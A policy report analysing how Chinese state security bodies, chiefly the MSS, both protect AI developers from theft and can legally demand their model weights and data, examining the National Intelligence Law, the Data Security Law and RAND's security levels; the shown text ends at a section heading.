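# Chinese state security institutions as protectors of AI developers and claimants on them

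## What is being compared, and the institutions involved

Companies that build advanced AI models own things that competitors, criminals and foreign governments want to steal. The Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's civilian intelligence and counterintelligence agency, tries to catch foreign spies who target these companies. Chinese law also allows it to require the companies' help. Any assessment of how secure Chinese AI developers are has to consider both roles.

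Security budgets and staff counts give an incomplete comparison of Chinese and Western developers because they cover only lab-funded security, meaning the staff, tools and controls that a developer pays for itself. They leave out state-supplied protection, which is security work or legal force that a government provides and that lowers the risk of theft. A Western company that spends five times as much on security as a Chinese one is therefore not necessarily better protected. When a counterintelligence officer stops a foreign service from recruiting an engineer, for example, the developer becomes safer but its security budget doesn't change. In a smaller example from June 2026, Jiang reported in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (2026) that the MSS had cautioned local developers about grey-market platforms that pass their requests on to foreign AI models.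 The ministry paid for that advice, so it doesn't appear in any lab's security budget.

The figures also leave out state access, meaning a government's ability to obtain a developer's weights, code, data or help by law, pressure or agreement. A developer that spends heavily on security may still have to give access to its home state, the state under whose law it mainly operates. The two omissions do not necessarily cancel out, because they concern different attackers. Protection by the MSS lowers the chance that an American agency gets a Chinese model, but not the chance that the MSS gets it. Western governments also help developers and make demands of them, so the correction applies to both sides of the comparison.

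### What a developer has to protect

The first asset to protect is the weights of models that the developer has not released. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. The American research organisation RAND (2024) focused its report *Securing AI Model Weights* on them for two reasons. They are the product of everything the developer spent on chips, data and research. They are also comparatively easy to guard, because a file of several terabytes can be kept on a few servers behind a narrow interface, and trying to copy it may well set off an alarm.

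Training methods are harder to guard. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's work to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Among language models released between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A thief who gets a method, rather than one model's weights, can improve every model they train from then on, provided they have the chips, data and engineers to use it. Methods are also spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and some of the most valuable are short enough to leak in a casual conversation.

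Source code and staff knowledge also need protection. Source code needs its own safeguards because a complete training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines, too many for anyone to memorize. Employees who leave take their knowledge with them, and no administrator can revoke it. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted ranked human intelligence, such as bribery, planted job candidates and careless talk, as the most serious category of threat to training methods.

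The last item on the list is user data, meaning conversations, uploaded documents and account records. Both RAND studies omit it because they are about the theft of AI technology. This report includes it because a security service may care more about what users type into a model than about the model itself.

RAND observes that once a developer has made a model's weights available for download, securing particular copies of them no longer has any value. Draft Chinese export controls of October 2026 similarly exempt technology that has already entered the public domain through open-sourcing or academic papers, according to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in a Chinese news magazine. This affects the comparison because several leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that the developer has published the weights. 荣 gives the example of DeepSeek, which released the full weights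 of its V4-Pro model under a permissive licence, while Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 remains closed. DeepSeek still has to guard its next model until release, along with its methods, code, user data and staff, but it has less to protect than Baidu. A low security budget at a company that publishes its weights may therefore reflect this smaller need, at least as long as regulators do not restrict open-weight releases.

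### Who might take it

Two of the four relevant kinds of attacker are criminals, who seek money through extortion or resale, and insiders who sell to rivals, who already have the access that other attackers must gain. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit. It describes the stolen material as chip designs and training software and does not mention model weights. The case shows that AI developers have much to protect besides their models.

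Foreign intelligence services have patience and money, and can combine hacking with recruitment. Chinese services are the obvious threat to an American lab, as American services are to a Chinese one. There is no reason to think the American threat is smaller. RAND cites press reports that US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011.

The home state differs from other attackers, and "attacker" may not be the right word for it. Like any other government, it may hack a developer or plant an informant, but it can also send the developer a written demand.

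The public record of theft is of little use for ranking developers against these threats, because a developer with no known thefts may have good security, poor detection, or nothing that anyone wanted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented case of stolen model weights as of December 2025. (Meta's first Llama model leaked online in 2023, but only after the company had shared it with researchers.) Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

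### How far a company can get without its government

RAND's 2024 report provides a common scale for such questions. It sorts attackers by the people, time and money behind a single operation, then defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the strongest attacker a system can probably stop.

| Level | Attacker the system can probably stop | Rough scale of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
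| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has less money but real access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, plus infrastructure built over decades |

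SL3 and the levels below it are meant to stop criminals and insiders, and SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop foreign intelligence services. Each level includes the measures of the level below. At SL3, a developer runs an insider-threat programme and reduces the number of people who can access the weights. At SL4, it isolates the machines that store the weights and vets its investors. At SL5, it keeps weights that are not in production use on a network with no outside connection, protected to the standard the US government requires for its most secret files.

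In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and thought reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. This was informed opinion, and the experts behind it disagreed sharply about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduced the security levels unchanged in 2026 and added a parallel set for training methods, whose top level includes travel restrictions and on-site living quarters for researchers. Gekker and colleagues have added a timeline, estimating that AI labs can reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years on private money, while SL5 needs at least five years and active government support. They argue that SL5 needs this support because only a government can run classified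 sites and supply counterintelligence support against state infiltrators, and because a company that pays for SL5 bears the whole cost while most of the benefit goes to the country. These conclusions call for some caution, since several members of the team work for a firm that sells security assessments to AI labs and could profit if governments follow the advice. Their agreement with RAND's earlier view is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the two studies share authors.

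If the estimate is roughly right, a company can reach only about SL4 on its own, and state protection matters most against the strongest foreign intelligence services. Two labs with the same budget could then differ considerably in how secure they are, depending on what their governments do to protect them.

Scoring a Chinese lab and a Western lab on this scale has two problems. The first is that RAND wrote its benchmarks as lists of things a company does for itself and put government action outside the scope of the study. An analyst who checks a Chinese lab's controls against them is again measuring lab-funded security, only in more detail.

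RAND also assumes in its scale that the thief is foreign. It acknowledges near the end of its chapter on attack methods that in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for cyber or physical operations at home, companies will find it significantly harder to secure their weights than the report implies. It names no country there. The scale therefore leaves out the home state, so a developer could reach SL5 against every foreign service and still hand over its weights in response to a lawful order at home.

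### Who does what in China

At least five Chinese government bodies have a hand in the security of AI developers, and only one of them is the MSS.

The Ministry of State Security (MSS) runs foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, partly through provincial and city bureaus. Chinese statutes call the ministry and its bureaus together the state security organs. The ministry oversees China's intelligence and secret police apparatus and answers to the Communist Party's top political-legal body, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). In a September 2026 essay, its minister, Chen Yixin, listed six main risks of AI, starting with the danger to political, institutional and ideological security. He also cited two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a leap in hacking capability, but did not allege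 that anyone had used them against China. These priorities give the ministry good reason to keep foreign spies out of Chinese labs. The ministry also has its own reasons to take an interest in what the labs build, and these may not match the interests of the labs' owners.

The Ministry of Public Security is the national police. It handles ordinary crime, including hacking for profit and much theft by employees, so a Chinese developer facing criminals or insiders is more likely to deal with the police than with the MSS. The ministry also has intelligence units, which is why laws on intelligence work reach beyond the MSS. It supervises the national scheme that requires companies to grade their computer systems by importance and secure them accordingly. Companies pay for this security themselves, so the spending already appears in the lab's budget, and an analyst adding up the lab's protection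 would count it twice by also crediting it to the state.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet and data. Companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public register them with the CAC, which also reviews certain transfers of data abroad. It is not an intelligence service, but the information it collects may reach other agencies.

The Ministry of Commerce handles trade and controls technology exports. It drew up the October 2026 draft on AI with the science ministry. It also speaks up for Chinese companies abroad. That same month it objected to US sanctions on Chinese AI firms, in a statement carried by Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

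The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, hosts the office that screens foreign investments for security risks. In April 2026 that office banned the American company Meta from buying Manus, an AI agent company that had moved from China to Singapore, and ordered the parties to undo the deal.

News reports tend to refer to all of these institutions as "China", "Beijing" or "the Chinese state", which can obscure who acted. In the Manus case, CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026) and China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) both have "China" in their headlines, but the second identifies the NDRC as the body that gave the order. 荣 reports that several ministries took part in the investigation beforehand. Still, the ban is evidence of what the NDRC's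 investment office can do, and it is a mistake to cite it to show the reach of the MSS.

In stories about AI companies, "the Chinese state" usually means the CAC, the commerce ministry or the NDRC. In the headline of Rao (2026), *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, however, "Beijing" means the minister of state security, Chen, whose essay the story covers. Chen published the essay in the CAC's journal, so a reader who traced it there could easily attribute it to the regulator. The only safe way to identify the institution is to check which body signed the order or made the statement.

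Having distinguished the institutions, this report takes the evidence in order of how firm it is. The laws come first, because anyone can read what they permit the state to demand. Next comes the protection that the state supplies, where much of the evidence consists of officials describing their own work. Whether the state has used its access is harder to establish, because a legal power does not prove that anyone has exercised it, and much of the evidence comes from unnamed sources and inference. The same questions must then be applied to Western governments before the two sides are ranked, since a Chinese lab will always look worse than an imaginary Western one with no government above it. After that comparison, the report returns to the analyst's two budgets to assess what they are worth.

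## What the National Intelligence Law can make an AI developer do

Foreign officials and commentators regularly cite China's National Intelligence Law as proof that Chinese companies must help the country's spies. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, passed it on 27 June 2017 and amended it in April 2018. It was China's first public law on intelligence work and has only 32 articles.

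Much of the argument about the law depends on single words, so the version matters. The amended Chinese text, the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国国家情报法* (2017), is the one to rely on. A Japanese translation by Japan's government trade body, JETRO's *中華人民共和国国家情報法* (2026), still listed the 2018 version as current in March 2026. An English version, the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), is a machine translation with errors on the points that decide whether a company can refuse to help the intelligence agencies. It gives people a right to "sue" the agencies, while the Chinese text only lets them report abuses and complain. It also omits the requirement that officers get approval before entering restricted places. The 2018 amendment seems to have changed only a list of departments in Article 24, which covers resettling people who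 have helped the agencies, so commentary from 2017 still applies.

### What the articles provide

| Article | Content |
|---|---|
| 7 | Every organisation and citizen must support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with law, and keep any of its secrets that they learn. The state protects those who help. |
| 8 | Intelligence work must follow the law, respect human rights and safeguard the lawful rights and interests of individuals and organisations. |
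| 12 | The agencies may form cooperative relationships with individuals and organisations, under state regulations, and entrust work to them. |
| 14 | When lawfully doing intelligence work, the agencies may require state bodies, organisations and citizens to give necessary support, assistance and cooperation. |
| 16 | Officers on a lawful task who have approval and show identification may enter restricted places, question people, and read or take relevant files, materials and items. |
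| 17 | Officers may take priority use of vehicles, communications tools, sites and buildings, or requisition them, and may install equipment where necessary. They must return or restore what they used, pay for it and compensate for damage. |
| 19 | The agencies and their staff may not exceed or abuse their powers, infringe lawful rights, seek private gain, or leak state secrets, commercial secrets or personal information. |
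| 27 | Anyone may report or complain about abuses. The body that receives the complaint must investigate promptly and tell the complainant the result, and nobody may retaliate. |
| 28 | Anyone who obstructs lawful intelligence work faces disciplinary action, a warning or up to 15 days' detention, and prosecution if the act is a crime. |

Article 5 lists "the agencies" as the state security organs (the MSS and its local bureaus), the intelligence units of the police, and military intelligence, so a lab could get a request from any of the three. The CAC and the commerce ministry are not on the list, but Article 5 also instructs other relevant state bodies to work closely with the agencies. This gives the CAC a legal basis for passing on to them what it learns when companies register their chatbots.

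Article 14 would matter more to a company than Article 7, which attracts the most attention abroad. Article 7 sets out a general duty but no procedure, while Article 14 lets an agency apply that duty through a specific request to a specific company. Translators differ on how forceful the request is. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, translated the verb as "may demand", and Du and Yu (2020), in *China Laws Portal*, as "may require". The verb in JETRO's Japanese translation can mean simply "ask for". The Chinese verb, *yaoqiu*, can carry any of these meanings. The law also does not define "necessary" or specify who decides what is necessary.

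On its face, Article 12 is voluntary. An agency could use it to hire a lab to test a model or adapt one for its analysts, much as it might any other contractor.

Later articles define the protection in Article 7 narrowly, as rescue for helpers and their close relatives whose safety is in danger, and compensation for those who lose property by helping. It does not include defending a lab against hackers, so an analyst should not count it as state protection of the lab's technology.

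Tanner noted that the Counter-Espionage Law and the Cybersecurity Law had already given officials similar rights to enter premises, question staff and inspect records. He thought the 2017 law was new in its purpose. The earlier counter-espionage duties were mainly defensive, requiring companies to prevent spying and help stop it, while the 2017 law obliges them to support the state's own intelligence-gathering.

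### A request for the weights of an unreleased model

Suppose an officer from a city state security bureau visits a Chinese AI lab and asks for a copy of its next model's weights. The law is specific enough to work through this case.

The bureau would need help as well as a file, so the officer would probably cite Article 14, under which he or she could ask for the copy, for engineers to install it and for advice on adapting it. If the lab stalled, the officer could fall back on Article 16, but it fits weights awkwardly because it covers "files, materials and items", and none of the three Chinese words is the usual legal term for data. When the legislature rewrote the Counter-Espionage Law in 2023, it listed data separately from documents, materials and articles in its definition of espionage, as the English text in China Daily's *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023)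 shows. The lab's lawyer could therefore argue that Article 16 does not cover a digital file as such. The officer could answer that a hard drive is an item, or avoid the argument by using the separate power to retrieve data in the Data Security Law.

Article 17 would not entitle the officer to the model weights, since data is not on the list of things an agency may requisition. But it would let the bureau set up an office in the lab's building and install its own equipment there, which might make a request for a copy unnecessary. The duty to return things afterwards works much better for cars and offices than for a file, which the bureau could have copied.

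The officer would also need a purpose. Article 11 requires the agencies to collect intelligence on harmful acts by foreign organisations, or by people working with them. Weights are not intelligence of that kind, so the request looks weak if Article 11 marks the limit of intelligence work. But the bureau may want the model as a tool. Article 22 requires the agencies to use science and technology to get better at sorting and analysing intelligence, and a strong language model can do that work. Article 2 is broader still, covering intelligence that informs major state decisions or protects economic and social development. A leading AI model is plausibly relevant to both.

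The lab can respond in several ways short of refusal. It can ask to see identification and confirmation of the approval, and ask what task the weights are for and why the task requires them. It can offer more limited access, such as an account on a server the lab controls, so that the bureau can use the model without holding the weights. The lab could also cite Article 19's ban on leaking commercial secrets, but that would only prohibit an officer from passing the weights to a rival lab, not the bureau from keeping them for its own use. The broader protection of "lawful rights and interests" in Articles 8 and 19 gives the lab a better argument, but only if someone is willing to hear it.

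Nobody outside the state security system is clearly responsible for reviewing a lab's complaint about a request. Article 27 requires the intelligence agencies to offer convenient channels for complaints but does not name the body that receives them, and Tanner pointed out that companies may be limited to complaining to the agencies themselves. He found no procedure for suspending a request during a review or for suing over it. Several articles also depend on "relevant state regulations". Tanner warned that officials might keep these secret, so the lab may be unable to check whether the officer got the right approval.

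Some procedural rules are public. *Navigating China's National Security Compliance*, a guide by the large Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, describes rules that set approval levels and time limits for state security organs when they enforce the Counter-Espionage Law and related legislation. It is unclear whether these rules cover a request for help under Article 14 of the National Intelligence Law.

On paper, a lab that refused would face little punishment. Article 28 has no fine, and its specific penalties fall mainly on individuals, who face disciplinary action, a warning or up to 15 days in detention. The state security organs can impose the warning or the detention themselves, so the bureau that made the request could also punish the refusal. It would first have to treat the refusal as obstruction, which the law does not define. Tanner observed that the law does not distinguish obstruction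 from a simple failure to help. Deleting the model weights to keep them from an officer would be obstruction on any reading, but simply declining to hand them over might not be.

The chief executive would probably worry more about losing the state's cooperation than about the penalties in Article 28. The lab needs that cooperation to register its chatbot, export its technology and accept foreign investment. Officials could make any of these harder without mentioning the visit.

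Outsiders might never learn how the lab responded. Article 7 requires it to keep the secrets of intelligence work, and Article 29 sets the same penalties for leaking state secrets about that work as Article 28 does for obstruction. A lab that had given up its weights would therefore have reason to tell its customers the same thing as a lab that had never received a request.

### Whether the lab could refuse

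In effect, Tanner concluded that the law gives a developer no right to refuse. It imposes a duty to assist intelligence work and lets the agencies demand that help, but has no provision for declining. It also doesn't define "intelligence" or "intelligence work" in a way that would limit the duty. Tanner added that people whom the police question in criminal cases have no right to silence under China's Criminal Procedure Law, but left open whether the same rule applies when intelligence officers ask the questions.

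The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, an essay published by its intelligence service, also describes a duty on citizens to cooperate. American agencies have made similar claims with varying confidence. In June 2020 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, barred carriers from spending certain federal subsidies on equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. The Daily Journal's *FCC Designates Huawei As National Security Threat* (2020) quotes the agency's finding that the law compels Huawei "to assist the Chinese government in espionage activities". The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC, 2023) was more careful, telling American companies in a bulletin that a group of Chinese laws "may" compel their local Chinese staff to help with intelligence work.

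The drafting history does not settle how far the duty reaches. A May 2017 draft named enterprises among those who had to help, but the final law refers only to organisations and citizens. Tanner took this as a softening. *Kinas underrättelselag* (Carlsson 2025), a brief from the Swedish National China Centre, concludes instead that the drafters chose an unspecified word to cover every kind of organisation. An AI company in Beijing or Hangzhou is an organisation under either interpretation. The difference matters more for companies that operate both in China and abroad. On Carlsson's reading, the law covers a foreign company's branch in China but not its parent abroad, while a Chinese parent could instruct its foreign subsidiaries to cooperate. A Chinese lab would therefore gain little legal protection by storing its weights with a subsidiary in Singapore.

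The opposing case comes mainly from Huawei's lawyers, Zhong Lun, whose 37-page opinion the company gave to the FCC in May 2018. Yang (2019) set out the opinion's main claims in the *Financial Times* article *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?* and put them to other lawyers. Zhong Lun argued that no Chinese law lets the authorities demand a backdoor (a hidden route into a network), that intelligence officers must respect companies' legitimate interests, and that the National Intelligence Law does not apply to Huawei's subsidiaries and employees abroad. It also argued that officials may ask for help only for clear and specific counter-espionage goals.

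These arguments have some support in the law. Article 7 includes the phrase "in accordance with law", and Article 11 describes a largely defensive mission. Not all of Huawei's defenders were on its payroll or in China. Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, found the opinion unconvincing, but his blog post, reproduced in *Huawei* (2019), acknowledged that Jacques deLisle of the University of Pennsylvania had largely supported Huawei's position.

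Zhong Lun's claims are weaker when applied to the lab, however. The argument about backdoors concerns a request to sabotage equipment that customers will use, which no article of the law mentions. A request for weights fits the wording of Article 14 much better, because the company already has them. The argument about subsidiaries does not help a lab that keeps its weights in China. Lawyers told Yang that Huawei would find it especially hard to refuse to hand over data stored in the country, and one of them, Wang Congwei of the Beijing firm Jingshi, said it "cannot refuse".

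There are also reasons to discount the opinion as independent advice. Huawei commissioned it for use in a regulatory dispute. Huawei told the British parliament that Clifford Chance, a London law firm, had reviewed the opinion, but the firm said it was not authorised to advise on Chinese law. Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* reported that the review carried a disclaimer saying so. It also reported that Zhong Lun's managing partner was a deputy Communist Party secretary. Pieke, Drinhausen and Ohlberg, of the German research institute MERICS, objected that Huawei's legal analysis left out the State Security Law, which they considered the key part of the framework.

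Zhang Yesui, a Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs, said in March 2019 that China asks its companies to "strictly abide by local laws" when they work abroad, but he accepted in the same statement that organisations and citizens have to assist national intelligence work. The ministry therefore gave Huawei less support than it might seem. For a lab in China, abiding by local laws includes complying with the National Intelligence Law.

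Clarke and Jeremy Daum, another American specialist, think both camps give the statute too much weight. Clarke, a professor at George Washington University, concluded that China could still force Huawei to build a backdoor, as Wccftech's *US Legal Expert* reported. In his view, the Party-state could compel a company whatever the statute provided. Daum is a senior fellow at Yale's Paul Tsai China Center and founded the translation site China Law Translate, according to The Wire China. In a 2024 essay, he read the law much more narrowly than Tanner does. He doubted that its drafters meant Article 7 to require active spying, and stressed that it has no enforcement mechanism of its own because the penalties apply only to obstruction. He also suggested that "in accordance with law" might bring in limits from other statutes, such as the personal information law. Even so, he thought companies would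 struggle to resist a direct request from the security services.

Others have reached the same conclusion for different reasons. Carlsson argues that the law confirms an existing practice, and that basic power relations and custom make refusal difficult. Jerome Cohen, a veteran American scholar of Chinese law, says in *New Regulations on Discipline from CCP's Central Commission for Discipline Inspection* that the secret police are "free to ignore" any law when they see fit. This view fits a case from 2005, more than a decade before the National Intelligence Law existed, in which a Chinese court sentenced the journalist Shi Tao to ten years in prison after Yahoo gave the authorities information about his emails.

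Clarke and Daum are probably right about the main point, but the statute still gives officers a routine form for making requests and gives managers who comply some legal cover. It also makes it risky for a company to tell anyone about a request. A company may find it harder to bargain over a request that cites an article of the law than over an informal favour.

Tanner and Daum differ over what Article 7 requires and whether declining is a form of obstruction, but neither identifies a legal route by which a company could defeat a request that the MSS was determined to press. No published case resolves either question, so a lab that wanted to rely on a right to refuse would have no precedent to cite. Yang found no public example of a company resisting such requests other than by leaving the country. A partner at a Chinese law firm, who asked not to be named, told her that China "does not have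 such a litigation path". Her findings date from 2019, and the secrecy rules could have kept some refusals from becoming public.

### The TikTok ruling

The US Supreme Court decided a related case in January 2025 but did not resolve this dispute. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*, the court rejected a free-speech challenge to an act of Congress that would in effect ban TikTok in the United States unless ByteDance, its Chinese parent company, gave up control. No justice dissented.

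The court took its account of Chinese law from a House of Representatives committee report, and also cited the US government's evidence, rather than interpreting the National Intelligence Law itself. According to that account, ByteDance must "assist or cooperate" with the Chinese government's intelligence work and ensure that the government can access and control the private data the company holds. The justices did not discuss what "in accordance with law" means, what counts as obstruction, or whether a company could complain.

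They did not need to, because TikTok argued instead that China was unlikely to force it to hand over user data when China had more efficient ways to get it. The court replied that it owed "substantial deference" to Congress's predictions. It said the government could reasonably infer that China might use its relationship with ByteDance to get American users' data, even if it had not yet done so. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, wrote that the record showed China could require ByteDance to cooperate. He conceded that judging what a foreign adversary may do involves "large elements of prophecy".

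The ruling is good authority for the claim that a legislature may act on the risk of Chinese state access before anyone has shown that such access happened, but it is poor evidence of how large the risk is. The justices decided the case about a week after oral argument and stressed that their holding was narrow. They relied on the public record alone, not on the classified evidence the government had filed. The case also concerned the personal data of 170 million Americans. ByteDance develops TikTok's recommendation algorithm in China, but the court did not consider whether the MSS could demand the algorithm, which would have been the closest parallel to a demand for a model's weights.

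### Two common errors

A legal power is not proof that the state has used it, though many people treat it as such. The Cipher Brief's *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion article, claimed that the Communist Party had announced it would compel its citizens and companies "to steal secrets from the rest of the world". Article 7 contains no such order. It requires people to support intelligence work, which may mean stealing secrets but may also mean answering an officer's questions about a suspicious visitor. A Canadian member of parliament told a committee, according to openparliament.ca, that the law compels all Chinese nationals, at home and abroad, to work with agents of the state on request. Carlsson agrees that the duty extends to citizens abroad. But the duty is a claim the Chinese state makes on its citizens, and it doesn't show that the MSS has ever contacted a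 particular researcher at a Western lab.

The same caution applies to the example of the weights. The law makes it reasonable to ask whether the MSS has obtained models from Chinese labs, but it doesn't show whether the MSS has done so. A company's denial doesn't settle the question either, because a company that had received a secret request would have had a duty not to reveal it. Huawei, for example, said that no government had ever asked it to do intelligence work, a statement that *Huawei and the ambiguity of China's intelligence and counter-espionage laws* (Hoffman and Kania, 2018) contrasts with Article 7.

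Huawei's lawyers made the opposite error by treating a legal limit as one a company could enforce. Zhong Lun told Yang that the intelligence services must "respect and protect human rights", which is a fair paraphrase of Article 8. Before counting that limit as protection, an analyst would want to know who outside the agency can apply it and whether the company can reach them before handing anything over. Article 8 specifies neither. The approval in Article 16 sounds more like a safeguard, but the article does not require it to come from a court or any other independent body.

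The MSS may still have its own reasons to enforce these limits, since an officer who sells a lab's weights to a competitor embarrasses the ministry and harms a company that the state wants to succeed. Article 31 provides for disciplinary action against such an officer, and for prosecution if the act is a crime. The rules on commercial secrets may therefore give a lab some protection against a corrupt officer, though little against a request that the ministry has approved.

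## What the Data Security Law and reporting rules give the state

The state security officer who wanted the weights of an unreleased model would have a firmer legal basis in the Data Security Law, which took effect on 1 September 2021, than in the National Intelligence Law. Under the National Intelligence Law, the lab's lawyer could argue that a digital file is not among the things an officer may take. The Data Security Law answers that argument by defining data as any record of information, electronic or otherwise, according to the English *Translation* (2021) by DigiChina, a Stanford University project. Model weights easily fit this definition, as do source code, training sets and users' conversations.

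Most of the Data Security Law is about protecting data. Companies must guard their data, watch for risks and report leaks, and they may not give data to foreign courts without official approval. One article, a single sentence long, gives Chinese police and intelligence officers access to the same data. Other rules add to this access by requiring companies to help investigators, report flaws in their software and submit chatbots to a regulator.

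### How the law sorts a lab's data

Article 21 of the Data Security Law grades data by its importance to the economy and society, and by the harm that would follow if someone altered, destroyed, leaked or stole it. The law has two protected classes, important data and core data. Government departments and regions list important data in catalogues. Core data, which is managed more strictly, is data bearing on national security, the backbone of the economy, essential parts of people's lives or major public interests. Everything else is ordinary data, though the law's general duties still apply to it.

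The law does not mention model weights, so a lab has to check the catalogues for its industry and region, where a specific entry would determine the classification. For anything not listed, the criteria in Article 21 suggest roughly the following classes, though this is an interpretation and not an official classification.

| What the lab holds | Likely class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Ordinary | Anyone can download them, so a further leak does little harm |
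| Weights of an unreleased general-purpose model | Ordinary or important | The answer depends on how much the economy would lose if a foreign rival got them |
| Weights adapted for military or intelligence work | Arguably core | They bear directly on national security |
| Source code and training methods | Ordinary or important | A thief could use them to improve many models |
| Training data | Varies with content | Public web pages are ordinary, but bulk records from a ministry or hospital may not be |
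| Users' conversations | Mixed | Most are ordinary, but some users type in military, police or company secrets |

User data is the hardest to classify because the developer does not control what people type. A company that classifies its chat logs as ordinary data may be storing core data without knowing it.

Data in a higher class requires more protection and more reporting, both at the lab's expense. Article 27 requires every company to run a data security system, train its staff and take technical measures. Companies that work online must base these measures on the police-supervised scheme for grading computer systems. A company that handles important data must also name the people and the management body responsible for its security. Under Article 29, companies must monitor for risks and fix weaknesses at once. After an incident, they must promptly tell users and report to the authorities.

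Article 30 also requires companies that handle important data to assess their risks periodically and send the authorities a report on the type and amount of important data they hold, what they do with it, what threatens it and how they are responding. If a lab's unreleased weights counted as important data, the report would not include the weights, but it would reveal that they exist and where the lab thinks its defences are weak. That would help anyone planning to take them. A foreign intelligence service that broke into the regulator could read about the weaknesses of many companies in one place.

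The MSS could receive such information directly, because Article 6 makes the state security organs data security regulators within the scope of their duties, alongside the police and the departments that oversee each industry. The CAC coordinates the work on online data. Article 22 provides for a central system to share information about data risks and issue early warnings. A warning that reached a lab before an attack could help it, and would count as protection by the state. Because the system shares information, a lab cannot assume that a report stays with the department that received it.

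Article 24 provides for national security reviews of a company's data handling when it affects, or may affect, national security. The law's definition of handling includes disclosing data, so a plan to publish a powerful model's weights could in principle prompt a review. Review decisions are final, so a developer cannot appeal them.

### What police and state security organs can obtain

Article 35 lets the police and the state security organs obtain data when they need it to safeguard national security or investigate crimes. Officers must first go through "strict" approval procedures, and the organisations and individuals concerned must cooperate. A second English translation, China Daily's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), also uses "strict".

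Neither version defines what makes the approval strict. The article leaves the procedure to other state rules. It does not specify who gives the approval or what the officer has to show, and it does not mention a court or entitle the company to see the approval. A senior official in the same bureau might scrutinise a request carefully, but a lab cannot tell from the law whether that has happened.

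The power also applies to every class of data, so having its weights classed as core data would not help a lab resist the MSS. The classes determine how carefully the lab must guard its data from everyone else.

Article 35 suits the officer's request better than the National Intelligence Law does. Obtaining a file naturally includes copying it, and the article contains no duty to delete the copy later. The officer would have more difficulty justifying the purpose. A bureau could plausibly say it needed the weights to protect national security if it suspected a foreign service of tampering with the model. It would have a weaker case if it merely wanted a good language model for its analysts, because a useful model isn't obviously necessary. The lab could complain to the relevant department under Article 12, but that article doesn't suspend a request while the department considers the complaint.

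Article 38 of the Data Security Law allows state bodies to collect and use data only within their legal duties, and requires them to keep personal information and commercial secrets confidential. Like the comparable rule in the National Intelligence Law, it does more to stop an officer from leaking a developer's model weights to a rival than to stop a bureau from keeping them.

The fines for refusing are small. The amounts below are in yuan, at about 6.8 to the US dollar in April 2026.

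| Violation | Fine on the company | Fine on responsible individuals | Possible loss of licence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to protect data, report incidents or assess risks | 50,000–500,000 | 10,000–100,000 | No |
| The same, if the company refuses to correct it or causes serious harm such as a large leak | 500,000–2 million | 50,000–200,000 | Yes |
| Breaking the core data rules and endangering national sovereignty, security or development interests | 2 million–10 million | None specified | Yes, and possible prosecution |
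| Refusing to let police or state security organs obtain data | 50,000–500,000 | 10,000–100,000 | No |
| Giving data to foreign courts or police without permission | 100,000–1 million | 10,000–100,000 | No |
| The same, with serious consequences | 1 million–5 million | 50,000–500,000 | Yes |

The maximum fine for a company that refuses a Chinese officer's demand for data is about $74,000, a tenth of the maximum for helping a foreign court. A leading AI developer could easily afford the fine, but it would also be ordered to correct the refusal, so it would have no right to keep the data after paying. The officer could also use other forms of pressure, including detention for obstructing intelligence work and the lab's dependence on official approvals. The low fine is therefore poor evidence that a lab could refuse in practice.

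### Protection from foreign courts and police

Article 36 protects developers from open demands by foreign governments. It bars organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored in the country to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without the approval of the Chinese authorities. If an American court in a trade secrets case ordered a Chinese lab to produce its training code, the lab could answer that Chinese law forbade it to comply without permission.

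This protection is not always welcome. Even if the lab wanted to produce the code to clear its name, the decision would rest with the Chinese authorities, whose interests may differ from the company's. The American court might then penalise the lab for withholding evidence.

Article 36 offers protection against foreign subpoenas and police requests, but not against espionage, the foreign threat that matters most for model weights, because an intelligence agency can hack a server without asking for permission. The article also applies only to data stored in mainland China, so a copy kept by a subsidiary in Singapore appears to fall outside it.

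### Help, vulnerability reports and chatbot filings

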